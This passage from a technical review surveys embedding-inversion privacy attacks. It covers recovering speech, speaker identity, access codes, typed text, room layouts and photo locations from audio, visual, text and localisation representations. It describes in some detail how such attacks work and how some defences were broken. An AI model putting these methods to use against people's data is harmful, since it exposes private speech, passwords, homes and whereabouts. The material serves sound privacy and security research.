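*From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) is a larger study that avoids some of these problems and also tests reconstruction. It covers a sensor that detects people by sound so that a building can control its lights and heating. A small encoder on the device turns each second of sound into 32 numbers. Chae and Son trained a decoder to rebuild a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time, from these numbers. They converted the result to audio, which a speech recogniser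 then transcribed. Separately, they trained a classifier to identify the speaker among 40 people whose voices were not in the encoder's training data. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| What the device sends | Numbers per second | Words recovered | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full spectrogram | 6,400 | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Average and spread of each frequency band | 128 | 0.8% | 97.8% |
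| Embedding | 32 | 0.9% | 76.8% |
| Embedding, after subtracting background noise | 32 | 0.7% | 68.6% |
| Probabilities of 16 kinds of sound, from the noise-corrected embedding | 16 | 0.3% | 47.1% |

A failed speech reconstruction doesn't show that these embeddings are anonymous. Chae and Son suggest that words are probably lost because they depend on changes within a fraction of a second, which one vector per second blurs together. Pitch range and timbre stay fairly steady throughout a sentence, so they survive the averaging. Even the 16 probabilities, which measure only how likely each kind of sound is, were enough to identify the speaker nearly half the time.

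The word scores may come entirely from chance. The researchers counted correct words in the right order and ignored extra ones, because the speech recogniser produces long, made-up transcripts for unintelligible audio. These transcripts will contain some common words in the right order. A run with embeddings from other recordings would show how many words match by chance.

Lack of space doesn't explain the failure, since choosing three words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 50 bits, and 32 numbers stored with 8 bits each provide 256. The full spectrogram is a positive control for the speech recogniser and the conversion to audio, but it doesn't test whether the decoder could read words packed into a single vector. Chae and Son therefore conclude that their decoder and recogniser failed, "not that every attacker would".

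Their speaker test favours the attacker. The speech is clean and recorded close to the microphone, all 40 candidates are known, and the classifier trains on labelled speech from each of them. The speech also comes from audiobooks, with alternate utterances used for training and testing, so some of the accuracy may again come from the recording conditions. The test of speaker sex improves on Chhaglani's because Chae and Son trained on 40 people and tested on 40 others. Using the plain embedding, the classifier was right for 81.9% of utterances, compared with 53.0% for always choosing the more common sex.

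### Rebuilding a voice

Speaker-recognition systems also store templates, and existing voice-cloning programs could serve as decoders for them. Many of these programs take a speaker embedding and a text and read the text in that speaker's voice. The operator supplies the words, so a successful result shows that the embedding retains the voice but does not recover anything the person said.

*Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such programs by computing an embedding from a recording, generating new speech from it, and comparing the embedding of that speech with the original. The similarities were closer to those between different speakers than to those between recordings of one person. They were even lower when measured with independent recognisers.

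The researchers then fine-tuned a cloning program specifically for inversion. They had it read the same sentence every time, so that only the voice varied, and rewarded it for producing speech whose embedding matched the original. Independent recognisers accepted its output far more often than that of the ordinary programs. The attack in that comparison used embeddings estimated from a recogniser's similarity scores, not leaked embeddings, so the results don't directly measure how well a leaked embedding could be inverted.

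Rewarding only the match could also make the program too specialised. Against one independent recogniser, attacks using that version succeeded less often than attacks using the ordinary cloning program. The problem disappeared when Hwang and colleagues also rewarded the program for preserving the similarities between different speakers.

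## Text recovered from visual tokens and sentence embeddings

An image embedding may retain writing in the picture, such as a door code on a whiteboard, and a text embedding may retain the sentence a user typed. Many perception systems compute both, because models like CLIP compare pictures with text. Exact wording is a demanding target for inversion, since one wrong character can make a code useless.

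### Access codes on synthetic pages

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether someone who obtains a vision-language model's visual tokens can use them to read a short code in the original picture. Servers may cache these tokens between turns of a conversation, log them for debugging or send them to another machine. Most vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5, process pictures with a separate vision encoder. Encoder-free models such as Gemma4 and Fuyu instead turn each patch of pixels almost directly into a vector for the language model.

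The researchers generated document pages that each carried a five-character access code, and varied the code's position, size, rotation and background. No code appeared in both the training and test pages. They ran the same three-stage attack on every model. A decoder rebuilt the page from the token grid, a second program picked out regions of the rebuilt page that probably contained the code, and a text recogniser read those regions. The table shows the results of the larger test, which used 192 training pages and 48 test pages.

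| Model | Separate vision encoder | Codes read exactly | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu | No | 46 of 48 | 99.2% |
| Gemma4 | No | 42 of 48 | 96.3% |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 0 of 48 | 4.6% |

The program's first choice of region for the code was correct on every page for four of the five models, and on 47 of 48 pages for LLaVA-1.5. A smaller test, with 96 training pages, gave similar results. The attack recovered 21 of 24 codes from Gemma4, 22 of 24 from Fuyu and none from Qwen3-VL or InternVL.

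The attack on Gemma4 also worked on harder pages. With similar-looking decoy codes around the target, it still recovered 15 of 24 targets and never returned a decoy. Adding noise to the tokens or rounding them coarsely did not stop it. A decoder trained on artificially degraded pages reproduced the layout of 22 real receipts, invoices and bills, and the word "Received" was legible on one of them.

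### The sampling explanation

Zhou and colleagues argue that a reconstruction is readable only if the token grid samples the page densely enough to separate the strokes of each character, especially along the line of text, and each vector still describes the pixels in its patch. They tested the first condition by shrinking Gemma4's grid in different ways and attacking each version.

| Rows × columns × numbers per vector | Total numbers | Codes read exactly | Characters read correctly |
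|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 22 × 3,840 (original) | 1,013,760 | 21 of 24 | 96.7% |
| 12 × 22 × 1,152 | 304,128 | 16 of 24 | 93.3% |
| 6 × 11 × 3,840 | 253,440 | 0 of 24 | 7.5% |
| 6 × 22 × 3,840 | 506,880 | 0 of 24 | 30.0% |
| 12 × 11 × 3,840 | 506,880 | 0 of 24 | 20.0% |
| 4 × 22 × 3,840 | 337,920 | 0 of 24 | 19.2% |
| 8 × 11 × 3,840 | 337,920 | 0 of 24 | 1.7% |

The experiment gives strong evidence that positions matter more than the total count of numbers. Shortening the vectors left 16 codes readable, but pooling the grid to 6 by 11 positions left none, even though the two versions are similar in size.

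The evidence for horizontal sampling in particular is weaker. Of the two grids with 506,880 numbers, the wider one gave 36 correct characters out of 120 and the taller one 24, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap is clearer in the smaller pair, at 23 characters against 2. But character accuracy still fell from 97% to 30% with the 6 by 22 grid, which keeps all the original columns. Vertical detail must therefore matter a great deal too, as expected when E and F differ only in their lowest stroke. Fuyu's grid has just 16 columns, yet it yielded more codes than Gemma4's, which has 22.

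Pooling may also lose more information than coarse sampling alone. Gemma4's visual tokens are a nearly linear function of the pixels, so averaging neighbouring vectors, the usual way to pool a grid, is much like superimposing neighbouring patches of the page. A model that used larger patches from the start would not need to mix patches.

### Images in the key-value cache

A language model computes two further vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens. Servers keep these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Anyone who can read the cache may therefore be able to get a version of the picture even after the server has deleted the original.

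Zhou and colleagues trained decoders on Gemma4's cached keys and values for drone photographs of power lines. They scored the results by gradient correlation, which compares the edges in two images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 0.42 for the first layer's cache, compared with 0.0045 after shuffling the positions. The score fell to 0.17 at layer 6 and 0.15 at layer 12. The cache therefore exposes the structure of a scene. These results suggest an attacker could probably read codes there too, but don't demonstrate it.

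The visual tokens scored only 0.31, although the model computes the first layer's keys and values from them. By the data processing inequality, the cache can't hold more information about the photograph than the tokens do. The cache's higher score must therefore come from either a format that suits the decoder better or chance variation between training runs. In both cases, a low score from this decoder is a poor measure of what a representation retains.

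### Does a vision encoder protect text?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a vision encoder "functions as an implicit privacy boundary", which encoder-free models remove. Their experiments show convincingly that an attacker with fewer than 200 training pages can recover codes from encoder-free tokens. Their evidence that an encoder protects the codes is much weaker, because it consists of failed reconstructions.

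The reported figures show that some of the text survives. The attack recovered 67 of 240 characters from InternVL's tokens, while guessing among 36 symbols would give about 7. At that rate, and with independent errors, it would recover a whole code about once in 590 attempts, so recovering none of the 48 codes is unsurprising. Fano's inequality, applied to single characters, implies that the tokens retain at least 0.6 bits of information about each character, or about 3 bits per code. Character accuracy for InternVL rose from between 18 and 21% to 28% when the decoder trained on 192 pages instead of 96, which suggests that the decoder was short of training data.

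The Qwen3-VL results are a clearer sign of a decoder failure. On the drone photographs, the attack scored 0.021 on the encoder's pooled output but only 0.001 on the vectors before pooling, the same as with shuffled positions. The researchers ruled out undertraining and took the second score as evidence that those vectors carry no structure their type of decoder could recover. But the model computes its pooled output from those vectors, so they must hold at least as much information about the photograph, and the problem must have arisen when the decoder read them. Arranging the patches in the wrong order, for example, would produce a similarly low score.

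The models also differed in how finely they divided the page. Qwen3-VL's pooled grid had 60 positions and Gemma4's had 264. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model that has a vision encoder. They trained probes to name the character at a given position on a document page from the encoder's features. As the number of image tokens per page fell, so did the probes' accuracy:

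| Image tokens per page | Characters identified (chance about 9%) |
|---|---|
| 3,796 | 82% |
| 1,024 | 40% |
| 400 | 22% |
| 144 | 11% |

An encoder can therefore preserve individual characters, given enough tokens. The figures don't transfer directly to the access codes, because a dense document has much smaller print than a page built around one code, but they offer another explanation for the failure on Qwen3-VL's 60 positions. The connector after the encoder, which merges each block of four patches into one token, lowered probe accuracy from 84% to 76% for digits and from 56% to 41% for letters.

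### Stronger readers of small text

The Representation Autoencoders of Zheng and colleagues show that large decoders can recover fine detail from other frozen encoders. Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended that work to pictures of text in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They froze a SigLIP2 encoder, which turned each 224-pixel image into 256 vectors, and trained decoders on different collections of pictures.

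A decoder trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs failed to reproduce the fine shapes of letters, and had an rFID of 2.64 on pictures of text (lower is better). Increasing the training set to 64 million general images lowered the score only slightly, to 2.41. Adding about 9 million pictures of text lowered it to 1.62. The encoder stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the decoder's training. However, rFID doesn't measure whether the decoder drew the right letters.

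A more direct test uses the language model as the decoder. Rangapur and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 101,000 pages to make OCRia-1, which transcribes documents. On passages of tiny text, the model passed 7.9% of tests with 266 image tokens per page and 92.3% with 1,240. It passed 93.9% when they enlarged the same images to use 2,268 tokens, which added no detail. The language model could see the page only through the encoder's output, so that output must have retained any text the model transcribed correctly and could not have guessed.

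Guessing is a serious concern with ordinary prose, because many of the words can be predicted from context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested this in DeepSeek-OCR, another document reader with a vision encoder, by disrupting the meaning of sentences before turning them into images. Accuracy dropped substantially when the system had few visual tokens, which shows that it relied on context. With ample tokens, it read the disrupted text almost perfectly.

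These results are evidence against treating vision encoders as a general privacy boundary, because the encoders can pass on nearly exact text when the token grid is fine enough. They may still make an attack harder, and Zhou and colleagues' experiment is consistent with that.

The easiest way to test the claim further is to show InternVL and LLaVA-1.5 the same test pages at the same size and ask them to read the codes. Random codes can't be guessed, so correct answers would prove that the visual tokens held them, as long as the model has no other access to the page. Wrong answers would be inconclusive, because a model may fail to use what its tokens retain.

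The decisive experiment would be to train a much larger decoder on pages of random codes, increasing the number of pages from a few hundred to millions. The experimenter would adjust page sizes to give every model the same number of tokens per character, and run the same decoder on Gemma4 as a positive control. If accuracy for the encoder-based models levelled off near chance while Gemma4's codes stayed readable, the boundary claim would be much stronger. If accuracy kept rising with more pages, the encoder would only be making the text harder for an attacker to recover.

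Such an experiment should score characters rather than pixels. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a small error in a stroke can make a character unreadable while hardly changing PSNR or SSIM. Its benchmark of about 3,000 document images therefore runs text recognition on the original and the reconstruction, then counts the edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. With random codes, the experimenter already knows the correct text and can count matches directly.

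### Guessing a sentence and correcting the guess

A search system that accepts written queries embeds them too, and often stores embeddings of captions and documents. Most research on text inversion has used dedicated text-embedding models, so the reported success rates may not hold for CLIP's text encoder.

Early attacks on sentence embeddings recovered only an unordered set of words, which can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) trained a language model to generate the sentence, giving it the embedding in place of a first word. They argued that exact inversion is impossible in principle because the encoder pools many word vectors into one, so different sentences can share an embedding.

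That argument holds for arbitrary vectors but not necessarily for sentences, which are discrete. Encoding a text of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most about 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits. So every short text could have its own embedding, and the only difficulty may be finding the text that matches a given embedding.

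Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, turned this search into a loop called vec2text. A first network drafts a text $x^{(0)}$ from the target embedding $z$. The program then embeds the current draft with the same encoder, $\hat z^{(t)}=f(x^{(t)})$. A second network, the corrector, receives the target, the draft's embedding, the difference between them and the draft itself, and writes a better draft:

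$$x^{(t+1)}\sim p\left(x\mid z,\;\hat z^{(t)},\;z-\hat z^{(t)},\;x^{(t)}\right).$$

The program repeats these steps up to 50 times. It can also carry several drafts forward and keep those whose embeddings are closest to the target. The attacker must be able to query the encoder but doesn't need to see its weights.

Morris and colleagues trained the networks on 5 million Wikipedia passages, cut to 32 tokens, and attacked an open encoder called GTR-base. None of the first drafts matched the source exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% did, and using several drafts in each round raised this to 92.0%. The embeddings were the same throughout, so anyone who had stopped at the first draft would have badly underestimated how much text they retained. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the published GTR-base attack and recovered 94.0%.

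### Attacks with less training or fewer queries

An attacker has to train vec2text again for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids this retraining with ZSinvert, which uses an ordinary language model to generate possible continuations of a text. ZSinvert keeps the continuations whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target embedding, rather than the most probable ones, and then refines and corrects the result. This requires embedding many candidates. The method is designed to recover the meaning of the text rather than its wording, so exact matches would be the wrong measure of its success.

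*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that needs no queries while it runs. The decoder starts with 32 blank positions and fills them in over eight steps, each time using the embedding to adjust its internal signals. Because it revises all positions together, it can correct early mistakes, which a model that writes from left to right can't do. To train the decoder, the attacker must still embed a large body of text beforehand (2 million samples in this paper), but a limit on queries would not slow the attack after that.

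Xiao's decoder, with only 78 million parameters, recovered 81.3% of tokens from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 75 to 79% from two other encoders. These figures aren't directly comparable to vec2text's 92%, which is the share of whole texts recovered exactly. If each of 32 tokens had an independent 81.3% chance of being right, only about one text in 750 would be entirely correct. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but a typical result would still contain several wrong tokens.

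### Commercial text embeddings

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to embeddings from OpenAI and Mistral, with GTR-base for comparison. They used five kinds of text, with 800 examples of each, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
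|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The study had no run with shuffled or missing embeddings, but this matters little for exact matches. Without the embedding, a decoder could at best output the most common text every time, and its score would be that text's share of the test set. The 47.4% exact-match rate is therefore good evidence that the embeddings retain the wording of these instructions.

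The lack of a control matters more for comparisons between kinds of text. The health-related instructions were requests containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", and many probably followed patterns like "What are the symptoms of...". A decoder that has learned the pattern needs less information from the embedding, so the result doesn't show that encoders store medical language more precisely. These requests are also very different from patient records.

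A determined attacker could probably achieve higher rates. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction and kept one draft at a time. In Morris and colleagues' tests on an older OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, keeping several drafts raised exact recovery from 14.8% to 60.9%. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which many attackers could afford.

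OpenAI's embedding has 1,536 numbers, Mistral's 1,024 and GTR-base's 768, and exact recovery rates followed the same order for every kind of text. Size is a plausible cause, but the encoders also differ in training and design. Shortening one encoder's embeddings in steps and retraining the attack each time would separate the effect of size from those differences.

### How length and subject change the result

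Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens from their text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings, but only 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens. Some drop is expected because a longer text offers more chances for an error. If errors were independent and equally likely per token at both lengths, exact recovery would have fallen to about 28%. The remaining drop means that the attack also got a larger share of tokens wrong in the longer passages.

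The decoder's training explains some of the effect of length. Seputis and colleagues used a decoder trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, because Morris and colleagues had not released the one for 32. On 32-token passages it recovered 4.8%, compared with 60.9% for the specialised decoder working from the same encoder's embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, which is another reason to think that a specialised attack would recover more of their short instructions.

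Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar subjects. The GTR-base attack, trained on Wikipedia, recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages exactly but only 26% of clinical notes of the same length. It still recovered 89% of the patients' full names, which were invented and had been inserted into anonymised notes by other researchers. The first drafts contained 10.8% of the names, so most were recovered during the rounds of correction. The share of exact matches can understate the privacy risk, because a note with a few garbled medical terms may still identify the patient.

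Passwords are the closest counterpart to access codes, since they give the decoder little grammar or context. Seputis and colleagues embedded passwords from a real leak and used the 128-token decoder without retraining it. It recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "sandy13"), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The hard group included both random strings and passwords built from words, such as "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", so the 4% may be mostly the latter. The GTR-base decoder recovered no passwords, but it differed in both its encoder and its training data, so its failure doesn't show that GTR-base embeddings are safe for passwords.

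## Location and the appearance of private places

An embedding of a photograph taken at home can leak what the place looks like, where it is, or both. Either may be useful to someone who already has the other, such as a person who knows the address but wants the layout of the rooms. The evidence on appearance comes mostly from inverting the data that phones, headsets and robots use to find their own position. The evidence on location comes from probes, decoders that output coordinates, and tests of whole vision-language models.

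### How a device finds its position

Visual localisation works out a camera's pose (its position and the direction it faces) from its images. An augmented-reality headset needs the pose to keep a virtual object fixed to a real table. The device picks out keypoints, such as corners, and computes a local descriptor for each one, a short code that summarises the surrounding pixels. A server compares these descriptors with those stored in a map of the place. The map is a sparse cloud of 3D points, each with its own descriptor. Software builds it by matching keypoints across many photographs and calculating where each one lies in space. Once enough of the device's keypoints match points in the map, geometry determines the pose.

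The server therefore receives descriptors of whatever the user is looking at, and anyone who copies the map has a record of the place. *Analysis and Mitigations of Reverse Engineering Attacks on Local Feature Descriptors* (Dangwal, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that people long thought descriptors were secure because they contain only derived information.

### Images from descriptors and map points

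Binary descriptors look especially hard to invert. Each bit records which of two small spots in a patch is brighter:

$$b_i=\operatorname{sign}\left(\langle G_i,p\rangle-\langle G'_i,p\rangle\right),$$

where $p$ is the patch and the two products are the average brightness of the two spots. The BRIEF descriptor reduces a greyscale patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 bytes, to 256 bits. d'Angelo, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *From Bits to Images*, nevertheless rebuilt recognisable image content from such bits. They searched for a patch that agreed with the recorded comparisons and needed few wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns, to describe it. An attack from 2011 had instead looked up similar patches in a database, which reveals little about what the descriptors themselves contain. The 2012 method used no example pictures, so its prior could not have supplied the content.

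The formula also implies that no decoder can recover a patch's absolute brightness or contrast from these bits. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes both averages equally, and raising the contrast doesn't change which spot is brighter.

Trained decoders later produced much fuller pictures. In 2019, Pittaluga and colleagues reconstructed images from stored maps by projecting the 3D points into a virtual camera and training networks to complete the image. Dangwal and colleagues used only the data a localisation server receives, which is up to 1,000 keypoint positions per image and their descriptors. They trained one network for each kind of descriptor on 50,000 photographs and tested it on 9,800 others. They also ran an object detector on the originals and the reconstructions and counted the objects it found in both.

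| Descriptor | SSIM | Objects found again |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT, hand-designed | 0.675 | 32.6% |
| SOSNet, learned | 0.616 | 41.3% |
| FREAK, binary | 0.511 | 19.3% |

SIFT gives the closest reconstructions by SSIM, but SOSNet reveals more objects, which matters more to someone worried about what a stranger could see in a room. The test photographs came from a collection of public landmarks, so the results may not apply to homes.

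Much of the leak may come from the keypoints' positions. In Dangwal and colleagues' comparison table, the 2019 attack scored an SSIM of 0.578 from the points' depth alone, 0.597 with SIFT descriptors added, and 0.631 with colour as well. The breakdown is uncertain, however, because in their text they attribute the 0.578 to descriptors alone. Running the attack with the descriptors shuffled among the true positions would show how much the positions and descriptors each contribute.

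### Hiding the points and finding them again

In 2019, Speciale and colleagues proposed a defence that hides the positions of map points by replacing each point with a line through it in a random direction, as Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Seeing Through the Weights*. The line alone doesn't reveal where on it the point lies, but the server can still compute a pose, because the line of sight from the camera to a keypoint must cross the matching line in the map.

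Together, the lines reveal where the hidden points are. Map points cluster on surfaces such as walls and tables, so most points have close neighbours. If two points are 2 cm apart, the lines through them pass within 2 cm of each other, usually near the original points. The place where a line passes unusually close to many others is therefore a good estimate of its hidden point. In 2021, Chelani and colleagues used such density statistics to recover the points. Researchers then proposed pairing points, using rays instead of lines, or permuting coordinates, but a later attack recovered points from these versions too, using information about neighbours contained in the descriptors.

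Another defence hides the descriptor. Dusmanu and colleagues replaced each descriptor $d$ with a flat subspace that also passes through decoys $a_i$, which are real descriptors drawn from a database:

$$D=d+\operatorname{span}(a_1-d,\dots,a_{m/2}-d,\;r_1,\dots,r_{m/2}).$$

The $r_i$ are random directions, and $m$ is small, for example 2 or 4. The server receives $D$ with no label marking which point is $d$.

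*LDP-FEAT* (Pittaluga and Zhuang, 2023) broke this defence by assuming that the only realistic descriptors in $D$ are $d$ and the decoys, which is probably true because $D$ is a plane in the 128-dimensional space of SIFT descriptors. An attacker with the database can identify the decoys because their distance to $D$ is exactly zero. The attacker then estimates $d$ by averaging other database entries that are close to $D$ but far from the decoys. Without the database, the attacker can compare many protected descriptors, since decoys recur among them and the true descriptors rarely do. Images rebuilt from the recovered descriptors were better than those from inverting the subspaces directly. Pittaluga and Zhuang then proposed local differential privacy, which limits the leak mathematically instead of relying on attacks to fail.

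Both defences relied on each line or subspace being ambiguous on its own. The attacks resolved this ambiguity using knowledge of what real scenes and descriptors are like, and a generative prior supplies the same kind of knowledge in image inversion.

### Scene content from camera poses

A server's answers can reveal what a map contains even when the map itself is perfectly protected. The attack in *Privacy-Preserving Representations are not Enough* (Chelani, Sattler and colleagues, 2023) works because good localisation systems tolerate changes in appearance. A server that can recognise a room in different light may also match a picture of a similar chair to the chair in the room.

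The attacker films a chair from several sides, or downloads such a video, and builds a 3D model of the chair, which gives the camera's pose relative to it in every frame. The attacker then sends the frames to the server, which returns camera poses relative to the room. If the room contains a similar chair, many of these poses imply the same location for it; otherwise, the implied locations tend to scatter. The attacker places the chair at the location most of the poses imply, and compares the share of poses that imply it with the shares measured in rooms known to contain or lack such a chair.

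Chelani and colleagues present a proof-of-concept attack, tested on furnished IKEA scenes, that uses the server's normal answers to learn which objects are in a room and where they stand. The attacker never receives an embedding, so this is not embedding inversion. The attack works however the server stores its map. To stop it, the server would have to detect and reject pictures taken elsewhere, which is difficult when it must also accept pictures of a room that has changed.

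### A map stored as network weights

In scene coordinate regression, a network takes an image and outputs the 3D position of what each small part of it shows. The device computes its pose from these positions, without a stored map. Some researchers had written that such systems "preserve privacy by design" because they keep no points or images that an attacker could invert.

In June 2026, Nasypanyi and colleagues showed otherwise. Their main target was ACE, which combines a frozen general-purpose encoder with a small network $g$ trained for one place. The encoder turns each 8 by 8 block of pixels into a feature of 512 numbers, and $g$ turns the feature into coordinates. All the information about the place is in the weights of $g$.

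The attack begins by querying the system with photographs unrelated to the place. Because $g$ has learned only positions in that place, many of its answers fall on or near real surfaces whatever the photographs show. Next, the attacker discards unreliable answers by adding a little noise $\epsilon_k$ to each feature $f$ and measuring how far the predicted position moves:

$$s(f)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert g(f+\epsilon_k)-\bar x\rVert^2,$$

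where $\bar x$ is the average of the $n=4$ predictions. The attacker keeps the steadiest 20%. With the weights of $g$, the attacker can also adjust each feature by gradient descent to make $s(f)$ smaller. The program then divides space into cubes 2 cm wide and keeps those that collect at least five predictions.

To make pictures, the program places the recovered points and their features in front of a virtual camera. A second network, trained on 120 other indoor scenes, completes the view. The table shows average results for seven indoor scenes. F1 combines the share of recovered points close to the reference surface with the share of that surface the attack recovered.

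| What the attacker can do | F1 within 2 cm | F1 within 5 cm | PSNR of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send photographs and read coordinates | 62.3% | 82.8% | 15.00 dB |
| Also send chosen features | 70.6% | 89.6% | 15.22 dB |
| Also read the weights of $g$ | 77.3% | 94.2% | 15.32 dB |

The reference surface in this table is ACE's own output for its training photographs. This is a fair way to measure how completely the attack extracts what the network learned, but it overstates what an attacker learns about the actual room. When the reference came from a depth camera instead, the strongest attack's score within 5 cm fell from 94.2% to 61.7%, partly because ACE never learned some surfaces. The leak is still serious, since a stranger would have an approximate model of the room's walls and furniture.

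The pictures are much less accurate than the geometry. Their PSNR of 15.32 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 44 levels out of 255. As a control, Nasypanyi and colleagues shuffled the features among accurately placed points, which lowered the PSNR to 12.04 dB, or about 64 levels, and produced nearly solid-colour images. The pairing of features with positions therefore carries information about appearance, though the drop may overstate how much, because the picture network never trained on scrambled features. Features from another room would be a fairer control.

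Colour is the least reliable part of these pictures. ACE's encoder takes greyscale images as input, so the network that completes the view has to infer the colours without colour data, as earlier decoders did with grass.

The attack also worked on three systems other than ACE, though they usually leaked less. The version that sends chosen features also recovered bone surfaces from a network that aligns X-rays with a CT scan, again using unrelated everyday photographs as queries.

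Like extraction of training data, this attack exposes the people whose rooms the system mapped, not the device's current user. It needs the predicted coordinates for each part of the image. Nasypanyi and colleagues leave services that return only a pose to future work, but those services are still vulnerable to the attack that uses pictures of furniture.

### Naming the place in a photograph

Reconstructing a room's appearance doesn't reveal its address. To place a photograph within 1 km of where it was taken, an attacker must pick out about 3 square kilometres from the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land. That is one choice in 47 million, or 25.5 bits, almost as much as the five-character codes in the previous section. The attacker needs fewer bits in practice because people take most photographs in a small part of that area. An embedding of a few hundred numbers can easily hold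 this much information.

Vision-language models can indirectly test whether an encoder's tokens carry location cues. If a model receives a photograph only through these tokens, the data processing inequality implies that its output can't contain more information about the photograph than the tokens do. The tokens therefore carry location cues if the model identifies the place more accurately than it could without the photograph, provided that the photograph has no metadata and the model didn't memorise it in training. The test still works with web search if the search engine receives only text generated by the model, because the search then adds knowledge of the world but nothing about this particular picture.

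In October 2026, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (*Not Where You Think*) tested two commercial models on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. The models first listed visual clues, then used web search to help narrow the location from country to street.

| Model and method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, listing clues and searching | 25.7% | 58.5% | 94.9% |
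| GPT-5-mini, listing clues and searching | 17.0% | 48.4% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked directly without search | 7.6% | 39.2% | 86.3% |

A blind guess can't explain these scores. Of the photographs, 260 came from North and Latin America, so even if one guess could be within 2,500 km of all of them, it would be right only half the time. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because most of the photographs came from public collections. Only 46 were new pictures taken by members of the research group, and a separate score for those would be stronger evidence.

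These results are evidence about whole models and can't be attributed to a frozen encoder. Shi and colleagues treat both models as closed services and don't establish whether either has a separate encoder. If a model's tokens are close to raw pixels, as in encoder-free designs, it is unsurprising that they retain information about location.

An ordinary user could use a reasoning model to locate some photographs precisely. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 photographs they took in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. On average, reasoning models placed 11.6% of them within 564 metres, the distance Californian law uses to define precise location. Excluding models that often declined to answer, this was about twice the rate of 268 people without geolocation experience. Accuracy was lower for private homes than for people photographed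 in public places.

### Coordinates from frozen embeddings

Models that predict a location from an embedding provide more direct evidence. GeoCLIP, published in 2023, aligned CLIP's image features with the output of a second network that encodes coordinates, so that it could find the location that best matched a picture. It placed 14.1% of a standard set of 2,997 Flickr photographs within 1 km of their true location and 34.5% within 25 km.

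*X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with a diffusion decoder. The decoder starts from noise and generates an embedding of a location, guided by the photograph's pooled embedding. Another network then converts the location embedding into latitude and longitude. This is close to inversion, except that the decoder recovers the photographer's location instead of the picture. The best version placed 21.9% of the same Flickr photographs within 1 km and 48.6% within 25 km.

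That version used two frozen encoders, including StreetCLIP, which had been adapted for geolocation. A smaller experiment with DINOv3 alone is therefore more informative, because DINOv3 learns from images without captions. Wei and colleagues trained the decoder on millions of street-level photographs and tested it on others taken at least 1 km from any training location. It identified the correct country for 77.7% of them and the correct city for 17.5%. Guessing the same city every time would be right far less often, so DINOv3's pooled embedding must retain fairly precise cues to location.

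Repeated samples show which locations remain compatible with an embedding. For a photograph of Chicago's Cloud Gate sculpture, the decoder's samples agreed closely. For a forest track in Québec, the candidates were spread over Québec and southern Scandinavia, where similar forests grow, and one sample ended on the wrong continent. But Wei and colleagues used a guidance weight of 3, so the share of samples in a region isn't a reliable estimate of the probability that the photograph was taken there.

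Linear probes recover a coarser signal. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from many models' internal vectors. The probes' $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates they explain, averaged more than 0.4 for the larger models trained with text but mostly stayed below 0.3 for models trained on images alone. It reached about 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes.

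Even with an $R^2$ of 0.8, a probe that predicts longitude can often tell continents apart but is little use for finding a house. If the longitudes in a test set have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error is $70\sqrt{0.2}\approx31$ degrees, or about 3,500 km at the equator.

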